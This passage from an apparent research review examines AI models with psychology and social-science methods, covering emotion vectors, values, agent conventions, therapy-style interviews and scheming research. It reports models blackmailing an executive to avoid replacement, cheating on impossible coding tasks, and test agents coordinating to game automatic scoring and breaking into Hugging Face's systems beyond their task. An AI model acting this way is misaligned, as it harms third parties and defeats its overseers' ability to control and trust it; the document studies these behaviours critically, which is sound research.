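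The effect doesn't depend on safety training. Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests as in the safety-trained version. When they trained OpenAI's o3-mini with rewards instead of example answers, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the version with it. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, DeepSeek-V3.1's base model was affected in only one of two runs, and less strongly than the post-trained version, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish how post-training changes the effect.

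### Emotion concepts in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states related to emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, without using the word. They averaged the model's activations on the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all the emotions.

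The resulting vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for more. The "terrified" vector was more active at a dose of 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000, though the user sounded equally cheerful. The vectors also differed mainly in pleasantness and intensity, as human emotions do. The researchers don't find this surprising, since an analysis of the emotion words alone might show the same pattern.

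Steering provides stronger evidence. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities and scored each activity with the Elo system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by an average of 212 points. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would then win about 77%. The "hostile" vector lowered scores by 303 points, which would reduce the same activity's wins to about 15%.

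The vectors also affected more serious choices. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to 0%. In programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the model cheated about 5% of the time with "desperate" subtracted and about 70% with it added. In one example, the steered model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate, so someone reading only its text would have missed the cause.

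Human psychology predicts the effects of desperation and calm, but the effects of other emotions are less obvious. Adding "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, while subtracting "nervous" increased it. Strong anger also reduced blackmail, because the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

These states also differ from human emotions in how long they last and whom they belong to. A person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words. The model uses the same vectors to represent the emotions of the user, the Assistant and fictional characters. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state and found no convincing evidence of one, though a model that can look back at earlier text may not need one. They conclude that emotion concepts influence the model's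 behaviour, but do not claim that it feels anything.

Most of this structure seems to come from pre-training. The vectors' activity in the base and post-trained models correlated at .83 for neutral prompts and .67 for emotionally difficult ones. Post-training made the "brooding" and "gloomy" vectors more active, and the "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" vectors less active. The study covers one model, so it can't show whether emotion concepts have more influence in larger ones.

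### A theory of human awareness applied to a model

According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly outside awareness. A person can report information and reason with it once it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. Philosophers call this access consciousness. Whether it explains subjective experience is disputed.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude. They first searched for internal states that the model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's final activations, and therefore the words it is likely to write:

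*J* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>layer</sub>

The average covers 1,000 prompts and includes effects on later words as well as the next one. It therefore picks out words the model is generally ready to produce, even if it never produces them in a particular conversation. When Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers call the set of states that combine a few such words the J-space.

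The researchers then tested whether the J-space had other properties of a workspace. One is that different processes can use the same information. Once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Another is that most processing happens outside the workspace. According to Anthropic, when researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex abilities. General damage to the model would probably have affected its fluency too.

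A training experiment provides further causal evidence. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model's behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new ethical concepts from the J-space largely undid the improvement.

Post-training changes what the J-space contains. In the post-trained model, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appear there while the model is still processing the user's message. Gurnee and colleagues describe this change as the J-space acquiring the Assistant's point of view.

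Claude's J-space only partly matches the theory. In the brain, signals loop back and forth between regions, and information enters the workspace through sharp competition. The J-space works within a single pass through the network, and it is unclear whether anything like that competition occurs. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings do not show whether experience is present.

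Anthropic also invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that the study was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore a form of expert review, but not an independent replication.

### Finding only what one looks for

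Researchers who search for human concepts tend to find them. Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words and point out that the same method could find vectors for hunger or physical soreness. The Jacobian lens, in its main form, can show only concepts that correspond to a single token in the model's vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues expect models to have concepts that no human word describes, and both methods would be unlikely to reveal them.

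Steering only partly answers this objection, because it can show that a human concept has an effect but not that the concept matters more than others nobody has looked for. In the three models Lu and colleagues studied, differences between characters accounted for only 19–34% of the variation in activations during ordinary conversations. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and grammar of the text, but it could also include unnamed states that affect behaviour.

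Sparse autoencoders reduce the problem because researchers don't specify the features beforehand. But Wang and colleagues trained theirs on pre-training text, so it was better suited to finding features from pre-training than any created by post-training. Marks and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in the evidence for their theory. Features that a model reuses from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how much of the Assistant comes from human characters. The bias could grow as developers do more post-training, since that gives models more opportunity to form new features.

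Researchers can also give a direction too broad a name. A vector called "evil" might represent insults or villains in fiction, and still make a model's answers look evil on a short test. To check, researchers can steer with the vector and measure many kinds of behaviour, including some that should not change if the name is right. They can also test whether a narrower direction, such as one for insults, better predicts the whole pattern. Repeating this in models of several sizes, before and after post-training, would show whether human concepts describe the causes of models' behaviour better or worse as models grow and are trained further.

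## Observations of deployed assistants, groups of agents and clinical-style interviews

Observation helps researchers learn how often a behaviour occurs when people use a model for their own purposes, and what happens when thousands of agents (models that can act, for example by running programs or posting messages) interact. Experiments on a model's activations can't answer either question, but they can show what causes a behaviour in a task that researchers have chosen. Observers have much less control over the causes than experimenters do.

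### Values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values Claude expresses in ordinary use. They randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on judgement than on facts. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to guide a reply. For example, if a user complains of being in the wrong role at work, Claude might express "personal agency" by suggesting ways to reshape the role, or "professional growth" by suggesting new skills to learn from it.

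To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations and name the values. Human reviewers found the names accurate 98.8% of the time. The models named 3,307 values, which the researchers sorted into five groups: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal.

They also checked whether existing lists of human values would have been enough to classify Claude's. Every value in two well-known lists, by the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Milton Rokeach, seemed to have a counterpart in Claude's replies. But more than half of the values Claude expressed were practical or epistemic, and few human frameworks include anything like "logical coherence". A researcher who used only the human lists could not have classified many of Claude's values well.

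Schwartz's theory also requires a value to hold across situations. "Helpfulness", "transparency" and a few others came close to doing so, but most of Claude's values depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was especially common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

This suggests another explanation, that many of the labels describe the request more than the model. For example, a cover letter needs to sound professional no matter who writes it. Researchers could test this by giving the same requests to several models, or to people, and comparing the responses.

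Claude's refusals are better evidence that it has values of its own. In 3.0% of the conversations it strongly resisted the user's values, usually when the user wanted harmful or explicit content. It repeated one of the user's values in 1.2% of these cases, compared with 20.1% of the cases where it supported the user. When Claude resisted, the user's request doesn't explain why it expressed a value such as "harm prevention", although Anthropic's training probably does.

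Comparisons between Claude and its users are less reliable. Claude's values were concentrated on a few kinds of good service, while users' values were more varied. Part of this difference could come from the method, because Huang and colleagues inferred Claude's values from its choices as well as its words but, for privacy, took users' values only from explicit statements. They also acknowledge that Claude, which Anthropic trains to be helpful, may tend to find helpfulness in the conversations it analyzes.

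### Conventions in small groups

Social scientists use the terms norm, conformity and socialisation for ways a group affects its members. A norm is a shared expectation about how members should behave, which they enforce through approval and disapproval. Conformity is a change in what someone says or does to match the group. Socialisation is a longer process in which people take on a community's norms until these shape how they act. All three concern a difference between what members do in the group and what they would have done without it, so similar behaviour alone is weak evidence for any of them. It is especially weak among language models, because copies of one model will give similar answers even if they never interact.

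A convention is an unwritten pattern of behavior that a group shares, even though another would have worked as well, such as greeting people with a handshake instead of a bow. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether models form conventions by themselves. They repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24 copies of one model. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if the two letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five rounds but did not say that the agent belonged to a group.

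Whole groups still settled on a single letter, by about the fifteenth round for three of the four models. Groups of up to 200 agents also settled on one. The human concept of a convention describes this result well, but groups can form conventions without human-like members. A simple mathematical model whose agents only store past plays and guess from them produced much the same curve.

Groups of agents settled on some letters more often than others, even when single agents had no initial preference. With only the letters Q and M, agents of Llama 3.1 70B first chose each about half the time, but they favored M once they had a history. After two failed rounds, an agent that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Every agent had the same slight bias, so it grew as they interacted. In a group of people,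 individual biases might partly cancel out.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn a convention. An earlier experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25%. For the models it ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. One Llama 3.1 group abandoned its weaker convention with no such agents. The general pattern resembles that of human groups, but researchers couldn't use the human threshold to predict what a group of models will do. All four models are now old, and each group used only one model.

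### Do agents on Moltbook influence one another?

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, with over two million registered accounts in early 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in communities organized by topic. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether taking part changes what an agent writes. They measured how similar posts were by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

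To test the effect of votes, the researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent and checked whether its next ten were more like the most popular of them or the least popular. The agents' posts did not become more like their popular ones, and the results were almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting had no visible effect either, as an agent's next 20 posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on than its previous 20 had been. Over time, agents were as likely to move away from the average content of the site as towards it. The most influential agents changed from day to day.

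*MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 Moltbook agents over one month, found much more social influence. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes. They adopted their community's particular ways of interacting and objected when others broke from them, which is close to the definition of a norm. Hostile posts early in a discussion led to more conflict in the replies, though agents tended to withdraw and rarely escalated.

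Both studies may be right, because they measured different things. An agent can post more often after a success without changing its subject, and it can follow a community's format while still writing about the topics in its instructions. It can also post hostile replies without being lastingly influenced, since a model that reads an angry discussion is likely to continue in the same tone. Li and colleagues looked for changes that persisted across many posts, which is closer to what sociologists mean by socialisation.

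The design of the agents could also explain the lack of lasting change. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so an agent can learn from a vote only if the vote appears in its input or its stored notes. Ashery and colleagues put the result of every recent round in the prompt, and their agents responded strongly. A Moltbook agent that ignores votes may never receive them, so a better test of its social tendencies would make sure the votes reach it.

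People may also have written or directed some of the posts on Moltbook, so evidence of influence there does not always show that models influence each other. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of the site, cites a report by the security company Wiz that calls Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control".

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

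OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a computer security test and meant each to work alone. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They cooperated on ways to cheat the test's automatic scoring. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the scoring worked.

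The agents developed conventions for naming themselves, addressing replies and claiming tasks. One agent set up a personal inbox that nobody used. Another had the same idea about five hours later, apparently without knowing of the first, and other agents eventually copied the practice. Some of their rules also worked as norms. Agents could ask others to hold off or could veto a plan, and they complained when someone ignored a hold. When one agent asked the group whether it could email a real person for access to data, another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first agent dropped the idea.

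Conformity is harder to establish. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A person who wrote this would be giving in to the group. But about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies facing similar problems might all make the same choice without influencing each other, so near-unanimity is weaker evidence of influence here than in a human crowd, where people would otherwise have made different choices.

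The timing shows that the messages mattered, because participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that part of the attack worked. But that message gave the others useful information, so they could have joined without any wish to fit in. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted access to the scoring system or information about it. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour (an agent could have several motives). A shared goal and a promising opportunity explain most of this without social pressure.

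Some agents seemed to act altruistically by running experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, so that others could learn from the result. Whether this was self-sacrifice depends on whether a copy of an agent counts as a different individual. One agent handed its notes to a copy that had the same task and more time, which resembles teamwork but also one person resuming their own work. The agents did not always behave as a single self, since some hesitated, bargained or had to be talked into an experiment. But several believed that they had already lost any chance of passing, so they gave up little by helping. An OpenAI researcher also noted that the agents' training had included working with other agents in certain cases. They may have been repeating behavior that training had rewarded.

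Copies are also likely to share mistakes, as in the wisdom-of-crowds work described earlier. The agents believed that the scoring system would read their records to check how they had reached an answer. According to the investigators, it did not, but hundreds of agents acted on this belief for days.

The 90% figure covers only agents that were already using the board, a small minority of those OpenAI had started. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worry that it exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They did not have time to check the list of motives in detail. Claims about altruism or loyalty are therefore less reliable than the counts of agents and messages.

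### Interviewing a model as a therapy patient

A long interview can bring out behaviour that a questionnaire misses, but it also gives the interviewer more chance to influence the answers. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. They asked the models open questions about early experiences, relationships and fears, taken from a list written for therapists, and then gave them standard psychiatric questionnaires.

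Gemini and Grok described their training as a painful life story. Gemini compared pre-training to waking up in a room with a billion televisions on, and called the people who gave it feedback strict parents. Grok spoke of invisible walls and lasting caution. The prompts did not suggest this story, although the interviewer followed up on these themes once a model raised them. Claude repeatedly declined the role, said that it had no feelings and turned the conversation back to the user.

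Some questionnaire scores would be alarming in a person. On a common anxiety scale from 0 to 21, where 15 or more counts as severe, one version of Gemini scored 19. But small changes in presentation had very large effects. ChatGPT in its longest reasoning mode scored 12 when given one question at a time and 0 when given the whole questionnaire, which it often recognised.

The interviewer's manner mattered just as much. In a later experiment, Khadangi and colleagues gave the anxiety questionnaire in four interviewing styles. Scores reached the moderate or severe range in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist and 96% of sessions with a cognitive therapy style. They never reached that range when the interviewer was neutral or set firm boundaries. A score that depends this much on the interviewer can't be read as a stable level of anxiety in the model.

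The scores also conflicted with one another. All three model families scored relatively low on neuroticism in a Big Five questionnaire, even though some had extreme worry scores on the clinical questionnaires. In people, worry is a central part of neuroticism, so a real tendency to worry should have raised both scores.

Khadangi and colleagues argue that a stable "alignment conflict schema" underlies the models' answers, meaning a recurring way of talking about training, evaluation, constraint and worth. They don't claim that the models suffer. They counted how often 11 such themes appeared across 525 sessions, and the people or programs doing the counting did not know which condition each answer came from. Starting every question in a fresh conversation made little difference overall, so the models weren't merely elaborating on their earlier answers. The themes also appeared in a performance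 review that involved no therapy.

A simpler explanation for much of this stability is that these assistants have learned they are AI systems trained, tested and restricted by developers. They have little else to talk about when asked about their past or their difficulties. The 11 themes include constraints and paraphrased descriptions of training, so even an accurate, unemotional answer could count towards the total. When the interviewer set firm boundaries, the technical descriptions remained but the emotional language fell sharply. The stable part may therefore be mostly factual, and the distress may come from the therapy setting.

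The persona selection model would also predict such stories. A therapist's questions make the chatbot more likely to speak as a troubled client, and fiction has many unhappy machines. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions of a language model playing a cheerful robot or a human client. An equally dark story from the cheerful robot would be better evidence of something that persists across characters. Even if the distress is only part of a role, it could affect a vulnerable person who turns to the chatbot for support.

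### Lessons from research on ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language, when striking quotations misled scientists. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that developers did not intend. Summerfield, Luettgau and their colleagues all work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

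Washoe, a chimpanzee whom Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised almost as a child, learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She might have been naming the water and the bird separately, since both were in front of her, but many people took the signs as proof that she could combine words to express a new idea. The psychologist Herbert Terrace began as an enthusiast and recorded all his chimpanzee Nim's exchanges with trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had unknowingly prompted Nim's signs, much as Clever Hans's trainer had cued the horse. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, nearly all of them repeated requests for an orange to eat.

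Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories, and mental terms that the evidence doesn't justify. In one well-known experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs" and then gave them a chance to disable an oversight mechanism. A model that disables it may be scheming or following an emphatic instruction. Excerpts from the model's written reasoning don't settle which, because researchers disagree about how well such text reflects the process that produced the answer.

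They also separate capability from propensity. A model that deceives when told to has shown that it can deceive, but not that it tends to. They say the seriousness of the risk is the reason to demand better evidence.

One could object that waiting another decade to accept that apes could use language would have done little harm, whereas waiting for conclusive proof that AI systems scheme could be dangerous. Weaker evidence may therefore justify precautions even when it doesn't justify a scientific conclusion. By Dennett's standard, a phrase such as "the model is trying to pass the test" is also worth keeping as long as it predicts the model's behavior well.

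Some of these criticisms don't apply to the Hugging Face incident, which happened a year later. Nobody told the agents to attack another company, and the evidence covers hundreds of agents rather than a few chosen excerpts. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. It is less clear whether they were scheming. They often reasoned about misleading the automatic scoring or getting past automatic security checks, but the investigators' scans found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. "Cheating on a test" describes most of this behaviour with fewer assumptions than "scheming".

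The incident had no control condition, but researchers can add one more easily than Terrace could. They can't raise Washoe again with different trainers, but they can restart copies of the same model in a secure simulation and change one thing at a time. Some groups could receive solvable tasks, and some could contain several different models. Others could receive the same technical information with no sign that other agents exist. If the copies in those groups attacked just as often, conformity would not be needed to explain the attacks.
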